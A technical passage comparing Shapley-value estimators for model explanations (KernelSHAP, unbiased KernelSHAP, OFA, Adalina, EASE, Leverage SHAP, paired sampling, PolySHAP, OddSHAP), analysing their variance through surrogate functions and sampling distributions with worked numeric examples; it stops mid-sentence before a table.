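Chen, Seshadri and colleagues had also proposed a modified unbiased KernelSHAP that uses the square-root probabilities and a shift of λs for any number λ. With λ = 0, it is the linear-space form of OFA. The shared sampling probabilities led Li and colleagues to recognize this equivalence.

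The shift can greatly affect the variance. With three features, all the probabilities in the table are the same, so the estimators differ only in their shifts. Since v(empty) is 0 in the worked game, SHAP-IQ and unbiased KernelSHAP give identical results, with a total variance of 273 for one draw. Adding 100 to every value leaves SHAP-IQ's variance at 273 but raises unbiased KernelSHAP's to 66,873. SHAP-IQ therefore already includes the repair that would have helped unbiased KernelSHAP on the German credit data. With the shift 6s from the last row, the variance in the original game is 129.

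The shift can also be computed from the sampled values. Adalina, the algorithm that Li and colleagues propose, subtracts the average of v over the draws. For {1}, {2} and {1, 2} that average is 8, and the estimate becomes about (8.7, 5.7, 3.7) instead of (14, 11, −7). Li and colleagues call the algorithm adaptive, but its estimate is still linear in the sampled values once the draws are fixed, because their average is too. The estimate has a small bias because the average is computed from the same draws as the values it is subtracted from.

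The identity for OFA holds only for the linear-space form. The original algorithm keeps the same kind of averages as Stratified SVARM, each a total divided by the number of draws in it. Li and colleagues replace that number with its expected value, which for an average "with" feature i is s q_s/d times the total number of draws. The totals for each feature can then be merged into one running sum. For the 3,072 features of a small colour image, this reduces storage from about 19 million averages to 3,072 sums.

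The linear-space form can give errors where the original OFA gives none. Suppose v equals 1 on every subset, so that all Shapley values are zero. The original OFA returns zero once each of its averages has at least one draw, because every average is then 1. For the draws {1}, {2} and {1, 2}, the linear-space form returns 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3. The original is biased, since some averages may still be empty when the sampling ends. Li and colleagues observe that such biased estimators can nevertheless perform much better than their unbiased counterparts, and that this had no theoretical explanation yet.

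## How sampling probabilities and an approximating function set the error

Liu and colleagues prove that when an estimator draws its subsets independently, the sampling distribution q and a surrogate function h that approximates v determine almost all of its error in large samples. Some estimators use a surrogate explicitly, while in others it arises implicitly from how they compute the estimate.

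### Splitting v into a known part and a gap

Take any function h that gives a number to every subset. Shapley values are linear, so

φ(v) = φ(h) + φ(v − h).

If h is simple, a program can compute φ(h) exactly and needs samples only for the gaps, v − h. Let h agree with v on the empty set and on N, which the program evaluates anyway. Then

φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(h) + E{zᵢ(S) [v(S) − h(S)]},

where E is the average over all possible draws. The weight zᵢ(S) is 1/(s q_s) if S contains i and −1/[(d − s) q_s] if not, as in the expression that covers SHAP-IQ and OFA. It is the coefficient of v(S) in the Shapley formula divided by the probability of drawing S. The identity therefore holds for every h, however badly h fits, and a poor surrogate affects only the variance.

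Replacing E with an average over n draws gives an unbiased estimator with a total variance of V/n, where

V = sum over s of d R_s / [s(d − s) q_s] − (squared distance between φ(v) and φ(h)).

R_s is the average squared gap over the subsets of size s. In the three-feature game, both sizes have probability 1/2, and V is the sum of the six squared gaps minus the squared distance. Suppose h is 0 on all six subsets and 18 on N. The squared gaps are then the squared values of v, which add up to 315. Since φ(h) is (6, 6, 6), its squared distance from (10, 7, 1) is 42. V is therefore 315 − 42 = 273, which is the variance of unbiased KernelSHAP.

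Liu and colleagues show that four families of estimators have an error of the form

average over the draws of {zᵢ(S) [v(S) − h(S)] − φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(h)} + remainder,

for some h that does not depend on the draws. The families are weighted averages, self-normalised averages (which divide by the number of draws they received), regression-adjusted estimators and least-squares fits. The mean square of the remainder shrinks faster than 1/n, so V/n is the leading term of the mean squared error. Two estimators with the same q and h have the same accuracy in large samples, whatever their formulas look like.

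### The surrogate behind each estimator

Unbiased KernelSHAP's surrogate is zero because it averages the raw values of v multiplied by their weights. SHAP-IQ subtracts v(empty) before weighting, so its surrogate is the constant v(empty).

KernelSHAP's surrogate is the best additive fit to v, because only the gaps from that fit cause errors in the regression.

Stratified SVARM and OFA group subsets by their size and by whether they contain a given feature, and average v separately in each group. Liu and colleagues call these groups cells. Once a cell has been sampled, only deviations of v from the cell's mean can cause errors, so the surrogate is the mean of v in each cell, and it differs between features. For feature 3 of the worked game, it is 4.5 on the cell containing {1} and {2}, and 4.5 on the cell containing {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Wang and Jia's estimator of the Banzhaf value has the same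 structure, but with only two cells per feature.

The worked game shows how much the surrogate matters:

| Surrogate on the six subsets | Variance of one draw | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 273 | Unbiased KernelSHAP |
| 6 times the subset size | 129 | Unbiased KernelSHAP with every size equally likely |
| Mean value, 5.5 | 91.5 | Adalina |
| Best additive fit | 87 | KernelSHAP |
| Mean value at each size, 3 and 8 | 54 | The best shift that depends only on size |
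| Cell means, separate for each feature | 24 | OFA |
| Additive fit plus a constant for each size | 12 | EASE, with the best possible fit |

All seven rows use the same sampling distribution, yet the variance falls by a factor of nearly 23 from top to bottom. Biased estimators such as KernelSHAP and the original OFA can therefore be much more accurate than their unbiased counterparts. Both forms have the same q, but the biased one has a better surrogate, and its bias affects only the small remainder.

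The additive fit must match v(empty) and v(N), and the interactions in the worked game are positive, so the fit lies above v at every size in between. The gaps average −3 for single features and −4 for pairs. Allowing a separate constant at each size removes those averages and leaves gaps of −1, −1, 2, 2, −1 and −1. The constants shift every feature's Shapley value by the same amount because they depend only on subset size.

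No ranking of surrogates holds for every game, though. An additive function fits the four-feature model 10x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ exactly, so KernelSHAP's variance is zero. But cell means average over subsets with and without feature 1. If every subset size is equally likely, this leaves a variance of 22.5 per draw for each of the three features with smaller coefficients.

### Surrogates chosen on purpose

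Witter and colleagues' method, Regression MSR, explicitly fits a surrogate and then corrects for the surrogate's errors. The surrogate can be a tree ensemble because the exact Shapley values of trees are quick to compute.

Liu and colleagues give two conditions that a surrogate has to meet in practice. A program must be able to compute φ(h) quickly, because otherwise the surrogate only replaces one hard computation with another. There must also be enough draws to fit h. PolySHAP, a 2026 extension of KernelSHAP by Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, adds interaction terms to the regression, which makes the surrogate more flexible but harder to fit with the same number of draws. With every pair included, 100 features require 5,050 coefficients instead of 100.

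The corrected estimate is right on average even if the surrogate is a poor model of v, but a better surrogate needs a smaller correction. Survey statisticians use the same method when they know a population's total for an auxiliary variable, such as last year's income, and sample only to correct the prediction based on it.

### Leverage scores

The other choice is the sampling distribution. KernelSHAP draws size s with probability proportional to 1/[s(d − s)], copying the weights of the least-squares problem. Musco and Witter call this choice heuristic, though it seems natural to sample terms with more weight more often. They replace it with leverage scores, a standard tool from randomised linear algebra.

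The leverage score of a data point in a regression measures how far the fitted value at that point moves when the observed value there rises by 1. A score near 1 means that the fit depends almost entirely on that one observation, so omitting it is risky. For the Shapley regression, the score follows from the Shapley formula's weighted sum. Raising v(S) by 1 raises the share of each of the s members of S by 1/[C(d,s) s]. The fitted value on S is the sum of those shares, so it rises by

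1/C(d,s).

In the three-feature game, raising v(1) from 6 to 7 raises feature 1's share by 1/3, which is the leverage of {1}.

Each of the C(d,s) subsets of size s has leverage score 1/C(d,s), so the scores add up to 1 at every size. To sample in proportion to leverage, one can therefore pick a size from 1 to d − 1 with equal probabilities and then a random subset of that size. This avoids calculating the scores directly, which would require going through all 2^d subsets.

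Musco and Witter's estimator, Leverage SHAP, draws subsets this way and solves the same regression as KernelSHAP. Its draws do not follow the Shapley kernel, so the regression weights each squared gap by 1/[s(d − s)]. The published algorithm also draws complementary pairs without replacement.

With a number of evaluations of order d log(d/δ) + d/(εδ), Leverage SHAP produces an estimate whose objective, the weighted sum of squared gaps, is at most 1 + ε times its minimum with probability at least 1 − δ. This also bounds the error of the shares. If the weights are 1/[C(d,s) s(d − s)], without the kernel's factor d − 1, the squared error of the shares is exactly d times the excess of the objective over its minimum. In the worked game, the minimum is 14.5. KernelSHAP's estimate (8, 5, 5) from the draws {1}, {2} and {1, 2} has an objective of 22.5, so the excess is 8 and the squared error is 3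 × 8 = 24.

The guarantee is therefore tighter for games that an additive function fits well. Musco and Witter measure the fit with a ratio γ, the minimum of the objective divided by the variance of the Shapley values (with divisor d). The ratio is 14.5/14, or about 1.04, in the worked game and 0 for an additive game. In their experiments, the errors of all the regression-based estimators grew with γ. Leverage SHAP had about half the average error of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP, which also uses complementary pairs and avoids some repeated subsets.

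### The square-root distribution

The square-root probabilities of OFA and of Chen and colleagues' modified unbiased KernelSHAP, proportional to 1/√[s(d − s)], are the geometric mean of KernelSHAP's distribution and the uniform one. Li and colleagues prove that this choice has the best worst-case guarantee in their framework. The argument is short. Suppose we know only that v lies between −C and C and use the surrogate zero. Then no R_s can exceed C², and V is at most

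C² × sum over s of d / [s(d − s) q_s].

A sum of terms a_s/q_s, where the probabilities q_s add up to 1, is smallest when q_s is proportional to √a_s, which here gives the square-root distribution. The minimum is dD, where D is the square of the sum of 1/√[s(d − s)] over all sizes s. D stays below π² for any number of features d, so the worst-case variance grows only linearly with d.

For 100 features and C = 1, the three distributions compare as follows:

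| Distribution of sizes | Draws of size 1 or 99 | Draws of size 50 | Largest possible variance of one draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 19.5% | 0.4% | 1,025 |
| Uniform (leverage scores) | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1,025 |
| Square root | 7.1% | 0.7% | 812 |

KernelSHAP's distribution and the uniform one have exactly the same worst case, 2(d − 1)H_{d−1}, although they sample very different subsets. The square-root distribution removes the logarithmic factor, but the gain is modest in practice. It improves the worst case by 4% for 10 features, 21% for 100, and 45% for the 3,072 features of a small colour image.

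The square-root distribution also makes the sum of the squared weights zᵢ(S)² over the features the same for every subset, 6 in the worked game. The variance is then a constant times the average squared gap over the draws, minus a term that is usually small, so ordinary least squares on the sampled values comes close to minimising the variance directly. Witter and colleagues chose this distribution for Regression MSR for that reason, and they include the empty set and N among the possible draws.

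### Which distribution suits which game

The worst case assumes gaps of the same magnitude everywhere. If R_s is known, the best probabilities are proportional to √{R_s/[s(d − s)]}, so more samples are drawn from coalition sizes where the surrogate fits badly. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation.

Suppose KernelSHAP's additive surrogate is fitted to a game that is additive except for one interaction of size a between two features. The Shapley values split the interaction equally, so the fit is exact on subsets that contain both features or neither, and too high by a/2 on subsets that contain exactly one. A random subset of size s contains exactly one of the two with probability 2s(d − s)/[d(d − 1)]. R_s is therefore proportional to s(d − s), and the best distribution is uniform over subset sizes. With 100 features, V is 49.5a² for the uniform distribution, 56.5a² for the square-root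 distribution and 87.2a² for KernelSHAP's own. With ten features, V is only 15% higher for KernelSHAP's distribution than for the uniform one.

The Shapley kernel therefore provides good weights for the regression but mediocre sampling probabilities. Sampling from it produces many subsets of size 1 and d − 1, where the constraint already forces an additive function to fit fairly well.

The best distribution for bounded games can also do worse than the uniform one when the game is not bounded. Li and colleagues cite a game that Chen and colleagues constructed, in which the largest values grow in proportion to d, and state that the square-root version of unbiased KernelSHAP can do worse on it than the leverage-score version by a factor of √d. This does not contradict their own proof, which assumes that the values of v stay within a fixed range as d grows.

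However, the formula for V shows that the sampling probabilities alone cannot produce such a gap. With 100 features and the same surrogate, the square-root distribution has at most about 1.45 times the variance of the uniform one, and the ratio never gets far above π/2 for larger d. Scaling up v multiplies both variances by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. A gap of √d in that direction must come from another difference between the estimators, such as what each subtracts from v. Sampling alone can make the uniform distribution's variance much larger, though. If the surrogate fits badly only on subsets of size 1 and d − 1, the uniform distribution has about √d/π times the variance of the square-root one, or 3.5 times with 100 features.

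### How many evaluations guarantee a given accuracy

Variance describes the typical error. A query bound is a number of evaluations that keeps the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every game whose values lie between −C and C. Li and colleagues obtain one from an inequality for averages of random vectors. If M is the largest possible variance of one draw, then

(4M/ε²) log(2/δ)

evaluations are enough, provided that ε is not too large. For the square-root distribution, M is dD C², so the bound grows like d/ε² times log(1/δ). Earlier bounds for the same estimator were weaker. Bounding each feature's error separately and combining the results, as Li and Yu did for OFA, adds a factor of log d. Chen and colleagues' bound has 1/δ in place of log(1/δ). For a failure probability of 1%, that is a factor of 100 instead of about 5.

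With 100 features, values between −1 and 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the square-root distribution needs at most 1.2 million evaluations. KernelSHAP's distribution needs at most 1.5 million, using the exact harmonic number H₉₉. Li and colleagues' corollary for this case uses log d instead, which is slightly too small. With uniform subset sizes, subtracting a multiple of s from v makes their guarantee nine times weaker, because the shifted values can reach 3C. Yet in the worked game the same subtraction cuts the variance from 273 to 129. A method with a worse guarantee can still be more accurate, since the guarantee must also cover games that would not arise in practice, such as one whose value on each subset is randomly 1 or −1.

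These bounds apply to estimators that average independent terms. Chen and colleagues gave the first finite-sample bounds for KernelSHAP, and their framework also covers Leverage SHAP and unbiased KernelSHAP, for sampling with or without replacement.

### When the leading term can be trusted

V/n is useful for comparing estimators only if the remainder is small at realistic sample sizes. For unbiased KernelSHAP the remainder is exactly zero. For KernelSHAP it is mainly the product of the error in the inverse of the sampled matrix and the error from averaging the gaps. Both errors shrink like 1/√n, so their product shrinks like 1/n and its mean square like 1/n². Self-normalised averages have a similar product, of the error in a cell's share of the draws and the error in the cell's average.

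The constants in these terms grow with d, and Liu and colleagues work out how fast. They assume bounded values and a variance that does not vanish, and derive how many draws make the remainder negligible, up to a constant factor:

| Estimator | Order of draws | With 100 features and natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | d log⁴ d | 45,000 |
| Leverage SHAP | d log² d | 2,100 |
| Stratified SVARM, one feature | d log² d | 2,100 |
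| OFA, one feature | d log d | 460 |

Leverage SHAP is more accurate than KernelSHAP because no subset has an outsized effect on its regression. After reweighting, every draw has a leverage of d − 1, or 99 with 100 features. Under KernelSHAP's distribution, a subset of size 50 has a leverage of 259. Such subsets are rare, so a sample may contain too few of them to estimate the matrix accurately.

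The last row of the table is too optimistic because the bound for OFA has a second term, for cells that no draw has filled, which starts to shrink only when n is well above d^1.5. Only the draw {i} fills feature i's "with" cell for size 1, and its probability is about 0.035/100 under the square-root distribution. After 460 draws, that cell is still empty for most features.

The KernelSHAP row probably overstates the number of draws needed, because the bound gives a sufficient number, not a necessary one. Its 45,000 draws are about 20 times the SHAP library's default of 2,248 evaluations for 100 features. In the worked game, at least two draws are needed to determine a solution. The mean squared error over all two-draw samples with a unique solution is 58.5, and the leading term, 87/2 = 43.5, is 26% too low. Mayer and Wüthrich checked the corresponding formula on a game with only four features.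 Neither check is strong evidence about the approximation's accuracy with 100 features, where the draws cover a tiny fraction of the subsets.

### Learning the surrogate from the draws

Adalina, by Li and colleagues, uses the simplest surrogate that can be fitted to data, a constant. With the square-root distribution, the best constant is the mean of v over the subsets already sampled. The algorithm keeps running averages of v(S)zᵢ(S) and zᵢ(S) for each feature i, and of v(S), and combines them at the end. It stores only 2d + 1 numbers, so it works for thousands of features.

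Because the constant comes from the same draws, Adalina's shares lie, on average, 1/n of the way from the Shapley values to an equal split. In the worked game the squared bias is 42/n². The exact mean squared error at three draws is 31.2, compared with 30.5 if the best constant were known in advance and 91 for unbiased KernelSHAP. Li and colleagues prove that the extra error from not knowing the best constant is of order 1/n² in general.

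Adalina performed consistently well for semivalues other than the Shapley value in tests on decision-tree models for 12 datasets with 32 to 3,072 features. For the Shapley value, unbiased KernelSHAP could be significantly better. The version tested also used the square-root distribution, but it subtracted s[v(N) − v(empty)]/d instead of a constant. This suits a model whose output rises steadily from v(empty) to v(N) as features are added. In the worked game the constant does better, 91.5 against 129, because the interactions make the last step by far the largest. Both subtractions are special cases of a shift that depends on coalition size. The best such shift gives 54 in the worked game, so a method that learned it could do better than either.

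EASE, by Liu and colleagues, learns a richer surrogate and the sampling distribution as well. It works in two stages:

1. Spend 20% of the evaluations on a pilot sample from a fixed distribution, which for the Shapley value is the square-root one. Alternate three times between fitting h and choosing new probabilities for the subset sizes, each time minimising an estimate of V.
2. Draw the remaining subsets from the new distribution. Split all the draws into two halves, fit h on each half, and use it to correct the other half.

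The final estimate includes the pilot draws, each with its original sampling probability, so all the evaluations are used. The EASE-FO version uses a surrogate with a constant, one coefficient per feature and two terms that depend on subset size, log(1 + s) and (s/d)². EASE fits h to minimise the variance of the final estimate, whereas Regression MSR fits v as closely as possible on the sampled subsets.

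Liu and colleagues gave EASE the same type of surrogate as each competitor to separate the effect of this design from that of a richer surrogate. On an artificial game with 40 features, in which interactions of three or more features accounted for three quarters of the variance of the coefficients, EASE had lower error than additive Regression MSR, OFA and PolySHAP at every budget. Its advantage over Regression MSR shrank as simple terms became more important. These comparisons used ten runs on a single game for each setting, so they give little evidence of how the gain varies between games.

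On six real tasks, EASE-FO had the lowest error over most of the range up to 200 evaluations per feature. Its advantage was clearest for image patches and for two tasks that valued the training data from each of the 50 US states. The advantage was smaller on three tables of medical and crime data, where Regression MSR had nearly as low an error.

The learned distributions help explain the difference. Compared with uniform sampling, EASE moved 46% of the probability to other sizes on a task with data from the states, but only 6% to 7% on the three tables. The small shift on the tables would be expected if pair interactions dominate the gaps there, because uniform sizes are then already the best choice and most of the possible gain comes from the surrogate.

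Learning the approximating function also takes evaluations. A pilot of 5% of the budget gave errors 10% to 17% higher than the best larger pilot, while errors for pilots of 10%, 20% and 40% differed by at most about 9%. A second version, EASE-SP, lets each feature's effect vary with subset size, which requires on the order of d² coefficients. Its errors were nearly the same as those of EASE-FO with 40 features but larger with 80 and 160, where the same total budget left fewer evaluations per coefficient.

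## Drawing subsets in complementary pairs and without replacement

The variance is V/n when draws are independent. With the same number of evaluations, an estimator can often achieve much lower variance by drawing subsets that balance one another or by never drawing the same subset twice.

### Subsets and their complements

Paired sampling evaluates each sampled subset S together with its complement, the features outside S. Covert and Lee proposed this for KernelSHAP in 2021. The Shapley kernel gives a subset and its complement the same weight, so each member of a pair still follows KernelSHAP's distribution. Both subsets then enter the usual least-squares problem.

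The counterpart in permutation sampling is to run every random ordering forwards and then backwards. The backward run passes through the complements of the subsets in the forward run. In the three-feature game, the order 1, 2, 3 uses v(1) and v(12), and the reverse uses v(3) and v(23). The two orders give shares of (6, 9, 3) and (15, 3, 0), which average (10.5, 6, 1.5). The squared error is 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.5, as it is for the other two forward-backward pairs. The variance is 36 for a single ordering and 18 for the average of two independent orderings.

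| Estimator | Evaluations | Variance, independent draws | Variance, complementary draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 4 | 18 | 1.5 |
| KernelSHAP, leading term | 2 | 43.5 | 1.5 |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 2 | 136.5 | 79.5 |

The KernelSHAP row applies to large samples. With two pairs, the leading term predicts an error of 0.75, but the actual error is exactly 1.5 for any two different pairs in this game.

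Covert and Lee counted the samples each estimator needed to reach the same error on four datasets. Pairing reduced the number KernelSHAP needed by a factor of 2.5 to 14, about nine on average. For unbiased KernelSHAP, the factor was between 2 and 3 on three datasets and 41 on the German credit data. The large factor makes sense if most of the estimator's variance on that dataset comes from the average level of the predictions, because a constant added to v cancels within each pair.

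### When pairing helps the unbiased estimator

Covert and Lee also looked for a condition that guarantees an improvement. Let y(S) be a column that has v(S) in the rows of the features in S and 0 in the others. Unbiased KernelSHAP averages these columns and converts the average into shares with a fixed matrix C. Replacing 2n independent draws with n pairs reduces the covariance matrix of the shares by CGCᵀ/(2n), where

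G = −Cov[y(S), y(complement of S)].

If G is positive semidefinite, meaning that aᵀGa is never negative for any column a, pairing cannot raise the variance of any share or of any difference between shares. In the three-feature game,

G = [20.25, 9.75, 3.75; 9.75, 12.25, 2.25; 3.75, 2.25, 2.25],

which meets the condition.

Pairing does not lower the variance in every game. Covert and Lee prove that the diagonal entries of G are never negative, and conclude that pairing lowers the variance of each Shapley estimate. This does not follow, because those entries describe the averages before C converts them into Shapley estimates, and each estimate depends on differences between the averages. If we subtract 5.5 from every value in the worked game, the diagonal entries of G are about 3.06, 0.56 and 1.56. They are all positive, but the three estimates have variances of 6.5, 21.5 and 51.5 with a pair,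 compared with 4.75, 12.25 and 28.75 with two independent draws.

Li and colleagues found the exact criterion for the total variance. Write |z(S)|² for the sum of the squared weights zᵢ(S)² over the features, and suppose the sampling distribution treats sizes s and d − s alike. Pairing then helps the unbiased estimator if and only if

average over the draws of |z(S)|² v(S) v(complement of S) + squared distance of the Shapley values from an equal split

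is positive. In the worked game, |z(S)|² is 6 for every subset, the products average 12 and the squared distance is 42, so the total is 6 × 12 + 42 = 114. Half of that, 57, is the difference between 136.5 and 79.5 in the table.

If v never changes sign, no product is negative, so pairing cannot increase the variance. Subtracting 5.5 from every value gives v both signs, and the criterion becomes 6 × (−18.25) + 42 = −67.5. A pair still has a total variance of 79.5, but two independent draws now have 45.75. In Li and colleagues' experiments with decision-tree models, pairing likewise made unbiased KernelSHAP more accurate when v was positive and could make it less accurate when v took both signs.

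Adalina subtracts the average of the sampled values, but this constant also cancels within each pair, so the subtraction has no effect under plain pairing. Li and colleagues suggest applying Adalina to [v(S) − v(complement)]/2 instead. However, this function takes opposite values on S and its complement, so its mean is zero and the best constant to subtract is also zero. Their variance formula for the combination equals the one for pairing alone.

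### Odd and even parts

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, give a structural reason for the success of pairing. Every value function is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

odd part of v at S = [v(S) − v(complement of S)]/2,

even part of v at S = [v(S) + v(complement of S)]/2.

The odd part changes sign when S changes places with its complement, and the even part stays the same.

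The Shapley value depends only on the odd part of v. In a feature's Shapley value, each subset S of size s that contains the feature has the coefficient 1/[C(d,s) s]. The complement has size d − s and lacks the feature, so its coefficient is −1/[C(d,s) s], and the pair contributes a multiple of v(S) − v(complement). For feature 1 of the worked game, the sum is (6 − 3)/3 + (15 − 0)/6 + (6 − 3)/6 + (18 − 0)/3 = 10. The Banzhaf value and all other semivalues whose weights are symmetric in subset size also depend only on the odd part.

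Pairing also separates the odd and even parts in the regression. The squared gaps of a subset and its complement add up to twice the squared odd gap plus twice the squared even gap. An additive function that matches v(empty) and v(N) has an even part of [v(empty) + v(N)]/2 on every subset, because the shares inside and outside S always add up to the same total. The choice of shares therefore doesn't affect the even gaps, and the fit depends only on the odd ones.

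| Pair | Values of v | Gaps from the best additive fit | Odd gap | Even gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} and {2, 3} | 6, 3 | −4, −5 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| {2} and {1, 3} | 3, 6 | −4, −5 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| {3} and {1, 2} | 0, 15 | −1, −2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

Of KernelSHAP's variance of 87 per independent draw, the even gaps cause 85.5 and the odd gaps 1.5. Pairing removes the 85.5 completely.

The drawback of pairing is that each pair uses two evaluations to measure one odd gap. If the odd gaps contribute a variance of O per independent draw and the even gaps contribute E, then m evaluations have a leading variance of (O + E)/m with independent draws and 2O/m with pairs. Pairing therefore helps KernelSHAP when E is larger than O, and at worst it doubles the variance. The worst case occurs when every gap is odd, for example with three features when v is −1 on single features, 1 on pairs of features, and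 0 on the empty set and N. Two independent draws then have a leading variance of 3, compared with 6 for a pair. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that pairing never raises KernelSHAP's asymptotic variance, but they compared n pairs with n single draws, which use half as many evaluations.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues acknowledge that pairing is not guaranteed to improve accuracy. But in their tests with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 evaluations, regression was less accurate with unpaired subsets than with paired ones on every dataset.

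### Exact answers when interactions involve at most two features

Suppose features j and k have an interaction of size a. It adds a to v(S) if S contains both features, and a to v(complement) if S contains neither. The difference v(S) − v(complement) therefore gains a if S contains both, −a if it contains neither, and 0 if it contains exactly one. An additive function with a coefficient of a for each feature and a constant of −a takes the same three values.

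If no interaction involves more than two features, v(S) − v(complement) is therefore additive, and paired KernelSHAP returns the exact Shapley values once the pairs determine a unique solution. Without its three-way term, the small model is 6x₁ + 3x₂ + 6x₁x₂, with Shapley values of 9, 6 and 0. The pairs that start from {1} and {2} give the equations

φ₁ − φ₂ − φ₃ = 6 − 3,

φ₂ − φ₁ − φ₃ = 3 − 6.

With a total of 15, the only solution is (9, 6, 0).

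Mayer and Wüthrich proved this result in 2025. Their condition, any d − 1 linearly independent subsets together with their complements, is slightly too weak. When d = 3, the subsets {1} and {2, 3} are linearly independent, but they form a single pair, which determines φ₁ but not φ₂ and φ₃ individually.

Averaging an ordering with its reverse is exact for the same games. Each feature receives its interactions with the features before it in the forward ordering, and with the features after it in the reverse. The two orderings together count each of its two-way interactions once, so their average gives the feature half of each, as the Shapley value does. In the reduced model, the orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 give (6, 9, 0) and (12, 3, 0), which average to (9, 6, 0).

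Lundberg had stated this property in the SHAP library's documentation, and Mayer and Wüthrich proved it after finding no proof in the literature. Both methods need at least 2(d − 1) evaluations besides v(empty) and v(N), or 198 with 100 features. The result also gives a quick check for interactions among three or more features, which must exist if two forward-backward pairs return different shares.

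### Groups that do not interact

The two paired methods differ when only some of the features have complicated interactions. In the earlier small model, the fourth feature always contributed 5, but KernelSHAP with the draws {1}, {2} and {3} gave it a share of 14. Adding the three complements improves the estimates for the four features to 10.5, 7.5, 1.5 and 3.5. The three-way interaction makes the first three shares each too high by 0.5, and the constraint lowers the fourth by the total excess of 1.5.

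Orderings avoid this error because each one gives the correct total to every group that doesn't interact with the others. Mayer and Wüthrich call this the additive recovery property. If a group has only two-way interactions among its own members, one forward-backward pair also gives each member its exact Shapley value, however complicated the rest of the model is. Paired KernelSHAP doesn't guarantee this.

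The property can also reveal the groups. In a game with nine features in three separate groups of three, the covariance between the shares of features in different groups was exactly zero. In practice, estimated covariances are never exactly zero, so someone has to decide which ones to treat as zero.

Mayer and Wüthrich regard additive recovery as a clear reason to prefer orderings, but they found neither method clearly more accurate. In a ten-feature game, one ordering and its reverse gave a lower variance than one pair of subsets, but by their count used 20 evaluations instead of 2. After adjusting for that difference, they preferred paired KernelSHAP.

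### Adding interaction terms to the regression

PolySHAP removes gaps in a more direct way, by fitting a function that includes interactions. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, choose a list of feature groups and fit

g(S) = v(empty) + sum over j in S of φⱼ + sum over listed groups T inside S of φ_T,

where all the coefficients together must add up to v(N) − v(empty). The estimated share of feature i is then φᵢ plus φ_T/|T| for every listed group T that contains i, where |T| is the size of T.

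If the regression uses all subsets, this gives the exact Shapley values for any list of groups, even if the list leaves out important interactions. This is because the best additive fit is a projection of v onto the additive functions, and projecting v onto a larger family first gives the same result. In the worked game, a fit with all two-way terms but no three-way term has single-feature coefficients of 5.5, 2.5 and −0.5, a coefficient of 7.5 for {1, 2}, and 1.5 for each of the other two pairs. Feature 1 therefore gets 5.5 + 3.75 + 0.75 = 10, and the other two features get 7 and 1.

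This fit still leaves a gap of 0.5 on each single feature and −0.5 on each pair of features. These are the odd gaps of the additive fit, so the two-way terms have removed only the even gaps, which already have no effect under paired sampling. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco proved that, in general, KernelSHAP and PolySHAP with all two-way terms return identical shares when they use the same complementary pairs. The time to solve the regression grows with the square of the number of coefficients, so with 100 features the additive fit is about 2,500 times faster.

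They conjectured that the pattern continues at higher orders, and Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues proved it using a different basis, the Fourier functions. The Fourier function of a group T equals 1 if S contains an even number of T's members and −1 if odd. Replacing S with its complement changes the sign if T has an odd number of members and otherwise leaves the value unchanged, so each Fourier function is either odd or even. The linear combinations of Fourier functions up to order k are exactly the polynomials up to order k. Going from third to fourth order therefore adds only even functions, which don't change the shares under paired sampling.

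### OddSHAP

A third-order fit can improve on paired KernelSHAP, but 100 features have 161,700 groups of three. OddSHAP, the estimator that Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues built on the odd part, selects a small number of odd terms in three steps:

1. Draw complementary pairs without replacement, with equal probabilities for all subset sizes, and evaluate v on them.
2. Fit a gradient-boosted tree ensemble to the values, convert it to Fourier functions, and keep the odd-order interactions with the largest coefficients.
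3. Fit the single-feature terms and the selected interactions to the odd part of v, using one row for each pair.

The share of feature i is then the sum of −2β_T/|T| over the selected terms T that contain i, where β_T is the coefficient of T. The factor −2 is the change in an odd Fourier function from the empty set to N, and by the symmetry axiom, each member of T receives an equal part of that change.

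By default, OddSHAP keeps one term for every ten evaluations. With 10,000 evaluations and 100 features, that is 100 single-feature terms and 900 interactions. The trees only decide which terms to include, so they do not cause the lasting bias of an uncorrected tree surrogate. With fewer than ten evaluations per feature, OddSHAP instead returns the Shapley values of the trees, which can have that bias.

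Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues found that OddSHAP had the best average rank in their own benchmark. With one term for every two evaluations, however, it overfitted and became less accurate. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of evaluations, because the number of terms grows with the evaluation budget. The researchers recommend capping the number of terms for large budgets.

### Never drawing the same subset twice

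Sampling with replacement becomes wasteful when the number of evaluations approaches the number of subsets. With ten features, there are 1,022 subsets besides the empty set and N. KernelSHAP draws any particular subset of size 5 about once in 3,560 draws, so after 1,022 draws there is about a 75% chance that it has not yet drawn that subset.

A sample that includes every subset can still give the wrong answer, because the number of times each one appears is random. In the worked game, if paired KernelSHAP draws the pair with {1} twice and the other two pairs once each, it returns (10.2, 6.9, 0.9), whereas equal counts would give the exact values. *shapr* (2025), the description of an R package for Shapley values, notes that pairing gives a subset and its complement the same weight, but subsets of the same size can still have different weights.

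According to Musco and Witter, the SHAP library avoids part of the problem by evaluating all subsets of a given size when its budget for that size is large enough. *RelShap* (2026) adds that the library evaluates every subset once the requested number of samples exceeds 2^d − 2. With the default budget, this happens for models with up to 11 features. Musco and Witter found that drawing without replacement also makes Leverage SHAP more accurate when the number of evaluations is large.

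*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) describes a two-step method for drawing KernelSHAP's subsets without replacement. The method first sets how many subsets of each size to evaluate, using the expected counts from Wallenius' noncentral hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing items one at a time with probabilities proportional to the weights of the items that remain. It then draws that many subsets of each size at random, keeping complements together. The regression divides each subset's weight by its inclusion probability, the chance that it enters the sample. If the method evaluates 100 of the 300 subsets of some size, that probability is 1/3.

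The saving depends on the fraction of subsets that the program evaluates. If it averages n of N equally likely values without replacement, the variance is (N − n)/(N − 1) times the variance with replacement. The three pairs in the worked game show the effect on unbiased KernelSHAP:

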